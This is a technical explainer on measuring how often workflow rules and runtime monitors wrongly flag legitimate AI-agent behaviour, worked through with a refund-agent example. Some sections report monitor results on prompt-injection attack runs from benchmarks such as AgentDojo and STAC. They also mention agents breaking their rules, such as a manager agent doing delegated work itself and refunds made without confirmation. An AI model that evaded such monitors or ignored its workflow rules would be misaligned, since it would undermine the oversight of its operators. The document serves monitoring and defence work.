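# Measuring how often workflow rules flag legitimate behaviour by AI agents

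## Workflow rules for AI agents and what counts as a false violation

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and then does it, for instance by searching a database, sending an email or paying out money. Organisations usually restrict their agents with workflow rules, such as a fixed order of steps, an approval that must come first or a list of permitted actions. Software can compare each run of the agent with these rules and report the differences, but some of the reports concern runs in which nothing went wrong. For example, an agent might verify a customer's identity before looking up the order when the rule requires the reverse, which breaks the rule but harms nobody.

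Such a report is a false violation. Operators may loosen a rule that keeps interrupting good work, so it is useful to know how often a rule produces false violations. Most methods for measuring this come from process mining, which studies business processes through the records they leave, and especially from conformance checking, a branch that compares recorded runs with a model of the process. Researchers developed these methods for office staff and business software. The methods carry over to agents, though nobody seems to have published a study that applies the whole procedure to a deployed agent.

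### Agents, tool calls and traces

*Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an actor that perceives, reasons and acts autonomously, and a tool as a means that extends the agent's capacity to do so. For a language-model agent, a tool is usually a function in other software. A tool call is one request to run that function, and it contains the tool's name and arguments, such as an order number and an amount. The software around the model executes the call and returns the result, which the model reads before choosing its next step.

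A trace is the ordered record of one run, but definitions differ on what it includes. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) defines it as the sequence of tool calls followed by the final answer. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) also includes what each call returned. *CXBench* (2026), a test of customer-service agents in regulated businesses, also records messages, confirmations and submissions, and OpenAI's *Trace grading* includes the model's reasoning steps. The choice affects the count of false violations. A customer's "yes, go ahead" is a message, so a checker given only tool calls will flag a properly confirmed refund as unconfirmed. Measuring false violations therefore requires a trace that includes user messages, tool calls and results.

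Suppose an agent handles refunds for an online shop. Its workflow has six steps: look up the order, verify identity, check eligibility, get confirmation, issue the refund and notify the customer. The requirements behind the workflow, meaning the law, policy or purpose it serves, are looser. The shop only needs the identity check, the eligibility check and the customer's confirmation to come before the refund. The example is invented but ordinary. The AWS tutorial *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* has developers build a refund tool with rules on the amount, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses a refund request to illustrate how to test a support agent.

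### How a rule reaches the agent

The easiest method is to write the workflow into the prompt, the text that the model reads as its instructions, but nothing then forces the agent to comply. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, instructions shape what the agent tries to do but don't change what the software allows. An instruction also produces no flags, so somebody has to check the traces afterwards for violations.

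Developers can instead build the workflow as a graph of steps, in which code determines which step comes next and which tools the model may use there. This is common; *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found predefined, structured workflows in 16 of its 20 case studies. In one of them, the agent goes through coverage lookup, medical necessity review and risk identification in that order, and can choose how to proceed only within each subtask. False violations in a graph tend to show up as failed tasks or repeated attempts rather than as flags in a log. If the identity tool becomes available only at step two, for example, the agent never makes the early call, so there is nothing to flag.

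An external check between the agent and its tools examines each call before it runs, and can log the call, hold it until a person approves, or block it. Claude Code supports holding and blocking through ask and deny rules, and also has allow rules. It tests a call against the deny rules first, then ask, then allow, and applies the first match. A broad deny rule on every command to Amazon's cloud therefore blocks a harmless listing command even if a narrower allow rule permits it. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes the logging option, in which the system evaluates a new policy on real traffic and records the result without affecting what the agent may do. Elkoussy and Perez tried a milder check than a plain block, which stops an offending call with a warning but lets the same call through if the agent repeats it. All of these checks can use only what has happened so far in the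 run. They can stop a refund that comes before verification, but they cannot establish that the agent failed to notify the customer until the run is over.

Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, compared these methods on 97 simulated banking tasks ("declarative" in their title refers to instruction files in the prompt). The relevant rule required the agent to verify the customer before changing any record. Using DeepSeek-v4-Pro with the relevant bank documents supplied, the agent without any added structure completed 46.2% of tasks and made an unverified change in 4.3% of tasks. Instruction files barely changed the completion rate (48.4%). A state machine, which is a graph of steps with code controlling the transitions, cut completion to 20.0% and still allowed unverified changes in 4.4% of tasks, because its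 gate relied on the code's record of the agent's current phase, which was sometimes wrong. With a single check attached to the record-changing tools, none of the 467 changes was unverified, and the agent completed 49.0% of tasks.

The drop to 20% is not a false-violation rate, because Lim and colleagues did not sort the obstructed behaviour into legitimate and illegitimate. The state machine also restricted tools in every phase, capped retries and forced particular kinds of response, and each task ran only once per condition. The comparison does show that enforcing the same requirement can barely affect performance or greatly reduce it, depending on how much else the rule constrains.

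### Permitted paths and declarative constraints

A workflow model formally states which sequences of steps are allowed. *Supporting Autonomous Process Execution within a Multi-Perspective Constraint Frame via Numeric Planning* (Wittlinger, Acitelli and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to write one. The first prescribes the allowed paths and treats anything else as a deviation. A Petri net does this with a diagram in which tokens move from place to place, and a step can happen only when every place leading into it holds a token. BPMN, the standard flowchart notation for business processes, works in much the same way. The second approach, used by Declare, a language of declarative constraints, permits anything that no constraint forbids.

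The Declare template that matters most for the refund agent is precedence. In temporal logic one writes it as

$$G(\text{refund} \rightarrow O\,\text{identity})$$

where $G$ means "at every point in the trace" and $O$ means "at this point or some earlier one". In words: whenever a refund occurs, an identity check has already occurred. Two more constraints of the same form cover eligibility and confirmation, and these three state the shop's requirements in full.

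Six steps, each done once, can come in 720 orderings. The fixed sequence allows one of them, and the three precedence constraints allow 180. Many of those 180 make no sense, such as notifying the customer of a refund that has not happened. Adding two common-sense conditions, that the order lookup comes before the eligibility check and the notification comes after the refund, leaves twelve. All twelve meet the shop's requirements, but the fixed sequence flags eleven of them. It also flags a run with a second order lookup, or one with no lookup because the customer pasted in the order details. The false-violation rate depends on how often the agent takes these other routes, so it is not necessarily eleven in twelve.

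AI agents can take different actions when given the same task. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports 8,000 runs of four models, in which the steadiest model averaged 2.3 different action sequences on identical inputs and the least steady averaged 4.2. Models were right 82 to 87% of the time on tasks where they used at most two sequences, but only 41 to 65% of the time where they used four or more. Hard tasks probably cause some of both the variation and the errors, but some of the runs flagged by a workflow model that lists permitted paths will have real problems.

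A workflow rule can prescribe too much or too little of an agent's path. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that testing for a fixed sequence of tool calls was "too rigid", because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers had not foreseen. Anthropic says it is often better to grade what the agent produced. That is not enough for refunds, because an agent that pays the right customer without checking who they are leaves the same payment records as a careful agent. *MANTRA* (2026), which generates compliance tests for agents, rejects checks on the final state alone for this reason. Elkoussy and Perez give the example of a clinical triage agent that does its job wrongly by skipping a required contraindication check, even if its recommendation is right.

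Declarative constraints are a sensible compromise because they keep only the parts of the procedure that a requirement depends on. But they permit anything that nobody thought to forbid. If the refund agent issues two refunds in one run, a single confirmation before the first satisfies the precedence constraint for both. To prevent this, the shop would need a stricter template, alternate precedence, which also requires a new confirmation between one refund and the next.

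Calvanese and colleagues call the general idea framed autonomy in a research manifesto that grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. A frame is a set of rules, restrictions and regulations within which an agent decides freely. They distinguish a normative frame, which states obligations and prohibitions, from an operational frame, which states how to carry out the work. In one of their examples, an agent must reject student assignments submitted after the deadline. An operational frame might add that the agent must then retrieve the student's name and ID, record them in the database, and email the student. A single prohibition against deleting a rejected assignment without informing the student could replace those three instructions. The agent could then send the email before or after it updates the database.

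In these terms, the refund agent's six-step sequence is an operational frame, and its three precedence constraints belong to a normative one. *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues, 2026) begins to formalise the idea mathematically. It defines a strategy as a rule that picks the agent's next action from the history so far, and a guardrail as the set of strategies that respect the process and serve the agent's goal. Neither paper tests whether agents inside such frames draw fewer false flags.

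### Deviation and breach

A deviation is any difference between a trace and the workflow model. A breach is behaviour that breaks a requirement, whether or not any rule flags it. Dunzer, Liessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing business process violations*, argue for distinguishing the two, although they call a breach a "violation". They object that commercial process-mining software reports a great many deviations, most of which do not seem urgent to the people who run the process when analysts show them.

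Their opening example is a sales process. They used a conformance checker from the vendor Celonis to compare a simplified BPMN diagram of the process with data from SAP, a business software system. The most common deviation was a step missing from the diagram, the creation of a pro forma invoice (a preliminary bill). Staff create one when a customer asks for it, which takes a little effort and does no harm. Another frequent deviation, a delivery created after the invoice, was harder to judge. The first delivery may have been incomplete, the customer may have agreed to pay in advance, or the accounts department may not have known that the goods were still in the warehouse. The checker flags all three cases in the same way, and nothing in the diagram distinguishes them.

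Dunzer and colleagues then worked through cases from a German software firm of 300 employees, which they call MonCorp. The firm's process requires an American customer's tax exemption certificate to arrive before the invoice goes out. When it arrives late, staff sometimes reimburse the original invoice and write another without tax. MonCorp regards this as a workaround that keeps the customer happy. In another case, staff bypassed a system block on an embargoed country to serve an aid organisation there, which the law allowed. Redating an invoice is different, because the law requires the invoice date to match the delivery date and auditors can impose consequences. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one process manager's account of 20 requirements at one company. It shows that harmless deviations exist, but not how common they are.

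The distinction also depends on what counts as a requirement. Dunzer and colleagues include efficiency and company strategy along with law, contracts and internal guidelines. A refund agent that looks up the same order four times may be in breach under that definition, but only slow under a narrower one. A shop could even treat the fixed order of steps as a requirement, perhaps because its auditors want every file to look alike. The eleven alternative orders would then be breaches, and flags on them would no longer be false violations. Reviewers should write down the requirements before they look at any flags, because they could otherwise choose requirements that give roughly the rate they want.

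Breaches can also occur without deviations. A process engine can verify that a step took place and that its output had the right format, but, as *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) points out, it cannot verify that the content was sound. An eligibility check that misreads the purchase date still looks correct in the trace. De Giacomo and colleagues describe a similar case in a travel expense process, where internal trips need a manager's approval and customer-facing ones do not. The traveller chooses which type of trip to report, and the process cannot verify that choice.

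### Four outcomes and two rates

A flag is a report that a run or an action deviates from a rule, whether or not the system also blocks anything. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether there is a flag and whether there is a breach, shown here for a refund agent whose rule is the fixed six-step sequence.

| | No breach | Breach |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | False violation: the agent verifies identity before looking up the order, then does everything else in sequence | Correct flag: the agent issues the refund before verifying identity |
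| **Not flagged** | Ordinary legitimate run: all six steps, in order and done properly | Missed breach: all six steps in order, but the eligibility check used the wrong purchase date |

This table gives two rates that people easily confuse. The false-violation rate is the share of legitimate runs that the rule flags. The false share of flags is the share of flags that are false violations. Statisticians call the first a false positive rate and the second a false discovery rate.

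Suppose the refund agent completes 1,000 runs, of which 950 are legitimate and 50 contain a breach. The rule flags 95 of the legitimate runs and 40 of the breaches. The false-violation rate is 95 out of 950, or 10%, and the false share of flags is 95 out of 135, or about 70%. If the agent then improves so that only 10 runs in 1,000 contain a breach, the same rule flags 99 of the 990 legitimate runs and 8 of the 10 breaches. The false-violation rate is still 10%, but the false share of flags has risen to about 93%. A reviewer who reads only flags will wrongly conclude that the rule has got worse.

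The rate also depends on whether it is measured per run or per action. If each of the 950 legitimate runs has six actions and each false violation concerns one action, the same 95 flags are 10% of runs but only 1.7% of actions. Both figures are correct, so a published rate means little without its unit.

Logs alone are not enough to calculate either rate. AWS's logging mode, for example, counts the requests on which a trial policy would have changed the decision. If that count stays at zero, the policy would block none of the current traffic and so would produce no false violations there. Any other count combines false violations with correct flags, and someone has to read the requests to separate them. Calculating the false-violation rate also requires reviewing the runs that the rule let pass, because the denominator includes all the legitimate ones, and people normally have no reason to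 open those runs.

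## Recording agent runs so that they can be checked

Agent software usually produces a mix of chat messages, tool calls, error reports and timing data. A conformance checker needs an event log, which is a set of traces in which each event has a case identifier, an activity name, and a time or position. *COMPASS* (Dorsch, Henselmann and Harth, 2025), a method for studying agents with process mining, treats these fields as the minimum. The case identifier groups events into traces, and the activity name is what the rules refer to. Whoever prepares the log has to choose both, and a poor choice can create false violations or hide real ones even if the rule is sound.

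Suppose a customer asks the refund agent in one chat to refund a pair of shoes and a coat from separate orders. The software creates ten records.

| No. | Record | Order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identity check | none given | passed |
| 2 | Order lookup | shoes | found |
| 3 | Order lookup | coat | found |
| 4 | Eligibility check | shoes | eligible |
| 5 | Customer message agreeing to the shoe refund | none given | none |
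| 6 | Refund | shoes | timed out |
| 7 | Refund | shoes | paid |
| 8 | Eligibility check | coat | eligible |
| 9 | Refund | coat | paid |
| 10 | Notification to customer | both | sent |

If the timed-out call moved no money, the agent's only mistake was to refund the coat without the customer's confirmation. With a good log, a checker that applies the shop's three precedence constraints (identity, eligibility and confirmation before any refund) would then flag only record 9.

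### Choosing the case

If each chat is a case, all ten records form one trace. The customer's agreement about the shoes then also satisfies the confirmation rule for the coat, so the checker misses the breach. If each order is a case, the coat's trace contains no confirmation and the checker correctly flags it. But the identity check has no order number, and if it is left out of both traces, the checker also wrongly flags both refunds as unverified.

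The usual remedy is to copy a shared event into every trace it concerns. Process-mining researchers call this convergence, and it can inflate event counts. *IBM Multilevel Process Mining vs de facto Object-Centric Process Mining approaches* (IBM's comparison of process-mining methods, 2025) gives the example of one payment that covers several invoices. If each invoice is treated as a case, the payment appears once per invoice, and the log contains more payments than the company received. Copying the identity check is harmless for a rule about whether a check took place, but it can produce the wrong result for a rule about the number of checks.

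The chat trace has the opposite problem, divergence, in which separate strands of work are mixed together. In the IBM example, a purchase order needs several pickups and deliveries. Each pickup comes before its own delivery, but the single trace doesn't record which pickup belongs to which delivery, so the steps appear in a false order and some look like rework. In the refund chat, a checker based on the fixed six-step sequence would treat the two order lookups in a row as a repeated step.

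An object-centric log lets one event refer to several objects, such as two orders and a customer, so the event doesn't have to be assigned to just one of them. *A Framework for Object-Centric Predictive Monitoring of Collaborative Processes* (2026) uses OCEL 2.0, an existing format for such logs. The analyst still has to decide which events to check together. In *An ER-Model-Based Framework for Case Notion Selection in Object-Centric Processes*, Kumar (2026) picks the main type of business object and connects two objects of that type only through objects that coordinate the work. In his data from an order-handling process, orders that share a package belong together, but orders for the same catalogue item don't. This grouped 1,000 events into 40 cases, the largest of which had 11 orders linked through four packages. When Kumar instead made one trace per order, the 114 orders followed 109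 different sequences, partly because events from jointly packed orders were interleaved. A workflow model that lists permitted paths would presumably flag many of those traces.

For the refund rules, a sensible case is one order within one customer request, with the identity check copied into it. If all of a customer's events were grouped into one case, last month's identity check would wrongly satisfy the rule for today's refund. The choice of case also sets the denominator of the false-violation rate. A hundred chats about two orders each count as 100 runs if each chat is a case, or 200 if each order within a chat is a case.

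Published studies of agent logs mostly avoid this difficulty because each run has one task. Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, gave a calculator agent the same sum 290 times and used the run number as the case. Dorsch and colleagues ran 69 database questions ten times each and treated each of the 690 runs as a case. A deployed agent's logs may contain several identifiers that could define a case. In the monitoring documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic lists separate identifiers for the session, for each user prompt, and for some multi-agent workflow runs. Clearing the conversation creates a new session identifier. If a refund system created one halfway through a request, and each session was treated as a case, the identity check could be in one case and the refund in the next, which would produce a false flag. It is best to store every identifier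 and choose the case later, for each rule.

### Mapping records to activities

Checking a rule about refunds requires identifying refunds in the records. The simplest mapping uses the tool's name as the activity, but that can lose important information, such as which agent called the tool. Fournier and colleagues used the agent's name together with the tool's name. Their calculator had a manager agent that was supposed to delegate all arithmetic, but in most of the logged runs it called the arithmetic tools itself. With tool names alone, those calls would have looked the same as legitimate ones.

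A tool's name also isn't enough when one tool does several jobs. If the shop's "update order" tool can change an address or pay out a refund, a checker can tell which it did only from the arguments. Elkoussy and Perez therefore record each call's arguments and its position in the run as well as the tool's name. Many systems leave some of this out by default. Claude Code, for instance, exports tool arguments only if an administrator turns that setting on, and even then it shortens any value over 512 characters.

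Confirmations are harder because they usually arrive as ordinary text. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a language model reads all the collected sessions, writes a shared list of activity labels, and uses it to label every turn. Different wordings of the same question become one activity, such as "request_confirmation". For the refund agent, missing the confirmation in "sure, do whatever's easiest" creates a false violation, while a breach goes unnoticed if the labeller takes "yes, that's my address" for a confirmation. Someone should check a sample of these labels by hand before trusting a rate based on them. The text may also be missing from the log. Claude Code redacts prompts by default, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft standard for agent records,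 makes message content optional.

Analysts sometimes merge small steps into larger ones to make a log easier to read. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026), for example, divides coding runs into five phases, such as implementation and validation. If the shop merged the identity and eligibility checks into one activity called "checks", it would no longer get flags about their order, but it would also lose the flag on a run that skipped the identity check.

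### Retries, failed calls and parallel work

Record 6 in the refund chat is a refund call that timed out, and record 7 is the retry. Suppose the shop uses alternate precedence, so that each further refund needs a new confirmation. If every refund call is logged as a refund, the checker flags the retry. This is a false violation, because the customer received only one payment. Dropping every failed call from the log removes that flag, but a call can time out even though the payment went through. The customer would then have been paid twice, and the log would show only one refund.

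The safest method is to record every attempt as an event with its outcome, and to state in the rule which outcomes count. "Unknown" should be one of the outcomes, to be resolved by checking the payment records. The mapping must also be the same for every run, because a change in how it treats retries would look like a change in the agent's behaviour.

Calls that a person or a rule rejected need similar care. Claude Code logs the decision to reject a call but no result, since the call never ran. A log made only from results therefore omits attempts that a check blocked, and these are the flags that a study of false violations needs most. A log that counts every request as a completed action shows refunds that never happened. *CXBench* records blocked submissions as evidence that the agent tried to submit without permission. It also distinguishes the agent's own tool calls from submissions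 that the surrounding software starts, so that a grader doesn't blame the agent for the software's submissions.

Parallel work makes the order of steps uncertain. An agent may hand parts of a task to other agents, called subagents, which can run at the same time. Suppose one subagent checks eligibility from 10:02:01 to 10:02:05 while another issues the refund from 10:02:03 to 10:02:08. Sorted by finishing time, the eligibility check comes first and the run looks correct, although the refund started before the check had finished. Sorting by starting time gives the same order. A log needs both times, plus a link from each subagent to the agent that started it. Claude Code's result events include the call's duration, so one can estimate when the call began.

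Elkoussy and Perez put all calls in a single order, which works for an agent that makes one call at a time. In other logs the order can be unknown, and *Partial Order Resolution of Event Logs for Process Conformance Checking* (2020) found that common ways of dealing with this severely bias the results of conformance checking. Steps that overlap, or share a timestamp too coarse to separate them, should stay unordered in the log.

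### Approvals and times

An approval record should show who approved what, and for how long. Claude Code's logs don't always do this. If a user approves a single call in an interactive session, the log labels the decision as the user's. If the user allows file edits for the rest of the session, only the first edit gets that label. Later edits are labelled "config", as are calls that a settings file or company policy allowed without asking anyone. A rule that requires a user's decision before every edit would flag all the later ones, even though the user had approved them. If the rule accepted "config" as approval, it would stop flagging those edits but would also miss edits that nobody approved. In non-interactive sessions, later calls keep the user label, so the same rule could have a different false-violation rate there only because of the logging.

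The refund agent would have the same problem if a supervisor approved all refunds below $50 for one afternoon. The log should store that approval once, with its limit and expiry time, and link it to each refund it covers.

Recorded times can be wrong as well as missing. *In System Alignments we Trust! Explainable Alignments via Projections* (2025) lists four relevant faults in logs: a real event is missing, the log contains an event that never happened, the order is unknown, and the order is wrong, for instance because someone recorded an event late. If a supervisor approves a refund by phone but types in the approval after the refund is issued, the log shows the refund first and the checker reports a false violation. Automatic event numbers can also be out of order. In Claude Code, a resumed session keeps its identifier but takes its event numbers from the new process, so a later event can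 have a lower number than an earlier one. Anthropic advises sorting by timestamp and using the numbers only to break ties.

### What happens when the log contains no approvals

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, provide the clearest measurement of how much the record matters. They took agent runs published by other researchers and replayed them through a monitor, a program that checks a stream of events against rules in temporal logic. Their main source was AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, office and Slack tasks. In some runs, the material the agent reads contains an attacker's instructions.

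They wrote five generic rules, each of which requires approval before one class of risky action: deleting or cancelling something, turning off a protection, moving money, sending data out, and changing settings or operating a device. These rules have the same form as the refund agent's precedence constraints. When GPT-4o ran without any defence, at least one rule fired on 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and on 36 of 123 benign runs (29.3%). The benign rate is uncertain because the sample is small, with a 95% confidence interval of 22.0 to 37.8%. Across 22 models, the share of runs on which at least one rule fired ranged from 48.4 to 91.7% for successful attacks and from 16.7 to 34.8% for benign runs.

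The rules fired so often on benign runs because agents in AgentDojo had no way to get the approval the rules required. The user sends one message at the start and the agent then works alone, so nobody can approve its actions. None of the 6,899 GPT-4o runs contained an approval, and the benchmark's 68 tools include none for requesting one. A rule that allowed moving money only after approval therefore prohibited it entirely. In the banking tasks, which often involve moving money, the rules fired on 97.4% of successful attacks but also on 79.2% of benign runs. In the travel tasks, they fired on only 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of benign runs. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of forbidden keywords would have given the same verdicts.

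These may not all be false violations. The benign label means only that the run contained no planted attack, so the agent may still have made mistakes of its own. A company might also require a second confirmation for every payment. But the AgentDojo user has usually just asked for the action the agent takes, and most people would accept that as permission.

The other two replayed attack collections had almost the same gap. STAC has 483 recorded attacks, each a chain of tool calls that look harmless one at a time, and no benign runs. The rules fired on the harmful last step in 347 of them (71.8%). Three other monitoring setups, including an independently built program, fired on the same number, so a bug in the monitor is unlikely to explain the result. Only six chains contained an approval recognisable from a tool's name. Searching the users' messages for permission raised the number of chains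 with an approval to 39, or 70 with a looser search, but the permission came before the harmful step in only three. R-Judge has 571 labelled agent records, two of which contain an approval. The rules fired on 23.6% of its unsafe records and 16.3% of its safe ones (44 of 270). The unsafe records they missed were mostly ones where the harm was in the content of a text.

Some agent logs do contain approvals, though. Kekatos and colleagues also examined 1,980 runs from tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose policy tells the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing any data. Users sent about seven messages per run, and in 1,039 runs (52.5%) they explicitly gave permission before the change. The agent had no approval tool here either, so a log of tool calls alone would have missed all of these permissions. The agent changed data in 88.7% of the runs, so permission came first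 in roughly 59% of the runs that needed it. In the rest, the agent may have broken the policy, or the user may have given permission in words that the search did not recognise.

Kekatos and colleagues consider the generic rules, with a false-positive rate of 29.3%, suitable for choosing runs for human review but not for blocking actions. They replayed stored runs and never reran an agent, so the figure does not measure how many tasks would fail because of blocking. A blocked agent might ask for permission, find another way to finish, or give up, and the task is lost only if it gives up.

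### How mapping and payee data changed the rate

Kekatos and colleagues sorted tools into classes by looking for certain words in the tools' names, which misclassified some of them. The list of approval words included "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also occurs in "slack". Calls that invited people to Slack or removed them from it therefore counted as approvals and switched off all five rules for the rest of the run. The word "transaction" made a tool that only listed recent transactions count as moving money. Correcting the approval words raised detection from 61.6% to 70.2% and the benign firing rate from 31.7% to 32.5%. Correcting the classification of read-only tools then brought the figures to the published 70.1% and 29.3%. The two errors had pushed the benign firing rate in opposite directions, so the original figure looked about right.

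They also labelled 54 tools by hand, without looking at the results, and the corrected word list agreed with the hand labels on 47 of them. When they replayed the runs under four different mappings, benign firing ranged from 26.0 to 43.9% and detection from 69.0 to 79.9%. The lowest figures came from ignoring every tool that the word list had put in more than one class. The hand labels, which are presumably the most accurate, gave the highest figures because they added risky tools that the word list had missed. The log contained no approvals, so any use of those added tools raised a flag. Depending on the mapping, the same five rules can flag 32 or 54 of the same 123 runs, so anyone publishing a rate should also report the mapping.

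Recording who receives the money made more difference than any of these corrections. For the banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues replaced "no transfer without approval" with a rule that fires only if the payee has never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. The new rule fired on 6 of 25 benign GPT-4o runs (24%), down from 11 (44%). (The 79.2% above is higher because it counts all five rules.) Detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. A similar rule for emails, which fires only on recipients who aren't in the user's contacts, reduced firing on 46 benign office runs from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%.

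Twenty-five runs are very few, so the payee rule was also tested on 700 benign banking runs pooled from many models. It removed the flag from 75 of these and added none, which gives a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻²³. That p-value overstates the evidence, because the new rule can fire only where the old one did, so it could not have added a flag, and because the pooled runs repeat the same tasks with different models. The size of the reduction is more informative. It was about 11 percentage points, roughly half the drop in the small sample. The gain was smaller still when all five rules ran together, because the other rules still fired on many of the same runs. Across all four kinds of task and many models, replacing the generic rules with the payee and email rules reduced the share of benign runs flagged from 29.0% to 24.2%, while detection barely changed (69.9% to 69.4%).

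Recorded history can also be forged, so a rule that relies on it is only as trustworthy as the record.

### Twelve fields for each event

Kekatos and colleagues propose that every event in an agent log have twelve fields. They give only the fields' names, and the right-hand column shows how the shop might fill them in for the coat refund.

| Field | Refund agent's entry |
|---|---|
| timestamp | when the refund call began |
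| actor | which agent, subagent or person acted |
| tool | the refund tool |
| action | payment |
| object | the coat order |
| recipient | the account that receives the money |
| source | where the account number came from |
| approval_id | the confirmation that covers this refund |
| session_id | the chat |
| state_before | order paid, not refunded |
| state_after | order refunded |
| trust_domain | whether the source is the shop's own system or outside text |

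These fields would solve most of the problems in the refund chat. An empty approval_id on record 9 would show that the confirmation was missing, whichever case the analyst chose, and the two state fields would show whether the timed-out call in record 6 had moved any money. The timestamp makes it possible to write rules under which an approval expires. None of the three attack collections has real timestamps, so Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs to test such rules. In one log, the monitor accepted a data export 12 hours after the user's consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours.

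The list is probably still too short for an agent that works in parallel. It has only one timestamp per event, so a reader cannot tell whether two calls overlapped, and it has no identifier that links a retry to the call it repeats. Adding an end time and a call identifier would solve both problems with little effort. The approval field also stays empty if nobody has a chance to approve anything, as in AgentDojo. A shop whose agent never waits for the customer's answer has to add that pause before it can measure a rule about confirmations.

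## Checking runs against the workflow model

Once agent runs are in an event log, software can compare each trace with the workflow model. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) describes three main groups of methods: token replay, alignments and rule checking. All three report where the log deviates from the model, but they can report the same deviation quite differently, which affects how easily a reviewer can recognise a false violation.

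In one run, the refund agent verifies identity before looking up the order but otherwise follows the fixed six-step sequence. The run deviates from that sequence but meets the shop's requirements, provided the agent did each step properly.

### Token replay

Token replay runs a trace through a Petri net and counts the mismatches between them. Rozinat and van der Aalst set out the method for business processes in *Conformance Checking of Processes Based on Monitoring Real Behavior*. In the refund agent's net, the six steps form a line, with one place before the first step, one after the last and one between each neighbouring pair. A token starts in the first place. Each step takes a token from the place before it and puts one in the place after it. If an event has no token to take, the checker supplies one, counts it as missing and continues.

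| Event | What happens | Produced | Consumed | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A token enters the first place | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Identity check | No token is available, so the checker supplies one | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Order lookup | Takes the starting token and puts one in front of the identity step | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Eligibility check | Proceeds normally | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Confirmation | Proceeds normally | 5 | 4 | 1 |
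| Refund | Proceeds normally | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Notification | Proceeds normally | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| End | The checker takes the token from the last place | 7 | 7 | 1 |

The token that the lookup put in front of the identity step is still there at the end, so one token remains. The usual score, called fitness, combines the four counts:

$$f = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{m}{c}+\frac{r}{p}\right)$$

$p$, $c$, $m$ and $r$ are the numbers of produced, consumed, missing and remaining tokens. With $p = c = 7$ and $m = r = 1$, fitness is $1 - \frac{1}{2}(\frac{1}{7}+\frac{1}{7})$, or about 0.857. A run that follows the sequence exactly scores 1. One token is missing because the identity check came too early, and one remains because nothing consumed the token from the lookup.

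Token replay is fast because it reads each trace once and doesn't search for a better explanation, but leftover tokens can hide later deviations. Suppose the agent in the example verifies identity again after the refund. The leftover token allows the second check without a penalty. The counts become $p = c = 8$ and $m = r = 1$, and fitness rises to 0.875, although the run now contains one more deviation.

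Rozinat and van der Aalst also assume that the analyst first removes every event whose activity doesn't appear in the model. This is reasonable for error codes and system messages. But if the refund agent called a tool that the workflow never mentions, such as one that exports customer records, this would remove the call before the check began. Rozinat and van der Aalst define a separate measure, log coverage, as the share of logged events that correspond to a step in the model. Log coverage is worth calculating first, and any events the model doesn't cover are worth examining.

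Token replay is a good choice for a first pass over a large log when the workflow already exists as a Petri net or something similar. It finds the runs that deviate, but it is less reliable for diagnosing what went wrong in them.

### Alignments

An alignment matches a trace to the closest run that the workflow model allows. *Replaying History on Process Models for Conformance Checking and Performance Analysis*, by van der Aalst, Adriansyah and van Dongen, defines alignments using three kinds of move. A synchronous move advances both the trace and the model by the same step and has no penalty. A log move advances only the trace, which means that the agent did something the model doesn't allow at that point. A model move advances only the model, which means that an expected step is missing. Log moves and model moves normally have a penalty of 1 each, and the checker searches for the alignment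 with the lowest total penalty.

The example has two cheapest alignments.

| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Moves 4 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Identity check misplaced:** trace | identity | lookup | none | remaining four steps |
| **Identity check misplaced:** model | none | lookup | identity | remaining four steps |
| **Lookup misplaced:** trace | none | identity | lookup | remaining four steps |
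| **Lookup misplaced:** model | lookup | identity | none | remaining four steps |

Each has one log move and one model move, so each costs 2. The checker calculates fitness by dividing this cost by the worst-case cost and subtracting the result from 1. In the worst case, no step in the trace is matched with a step in the model, which takes six log moves and six model moves. Fitness is therefore $1 - 2/(6+6)$, or about 0.833.

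The two alignments describe the same events but attribute the deviation to different steps, and a checker usually returns just one of them. Its report will list a missing identity check if it returns the first, or a missing order lookup if it returns the second. Across a hundred such runs, a manager could see either a hundred missing identity checks, which sounds alarming, or a hundred missing lookups, which doesn't, even though both steps took place in every run. Before acting on a count of deviations by step, an analyst should find out whether the checker had other equally good alignments and how it selects one.

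Assigning different costs to deviations can break the tie. Van der Aalst and colleagues suggest that skipping a payment could have a much higher cost than skipping a minor check. Suppose the shop raises the cost of a missing identity check to 5 and leaves the rest at 1. The alignment that treats the identity check as misplaced now has a cost of 6, and the one that treats the lookup as misplaced still has a cost of 2, so the checker reports the lookup as the misplaced step. The fitness score also rises to $1 - 2/16 = 0.875$, even though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed, because the worst-case cost is higher.

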